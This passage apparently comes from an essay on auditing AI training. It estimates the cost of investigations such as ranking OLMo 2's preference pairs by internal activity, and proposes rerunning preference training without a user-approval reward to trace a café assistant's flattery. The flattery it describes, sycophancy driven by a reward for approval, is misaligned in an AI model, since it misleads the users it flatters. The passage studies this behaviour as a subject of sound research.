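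The cost of an investigation depends mainly on how much retraining it needs. Xiao and Aranguri put the cost of ranking all of OLMo 2's preference pairs by internal activity at $30. If that cost grew in proportion to the number of parameters, it would be about $3,000 for a model 100 times as large. Retraining costs more, and the investigators' own analysis can too. Commenters on LessWrong report that METR's team used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models to study the transcripts, at OpenAI's expense.

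A developer could repeat only the training stage under suspicion. For the café assistant, it could repeat preference training once without the reward for user approval. Outsiders could then see how much of the flattery depended on that reward, provided they could query the resulting model and confirm that nothing else had changed.
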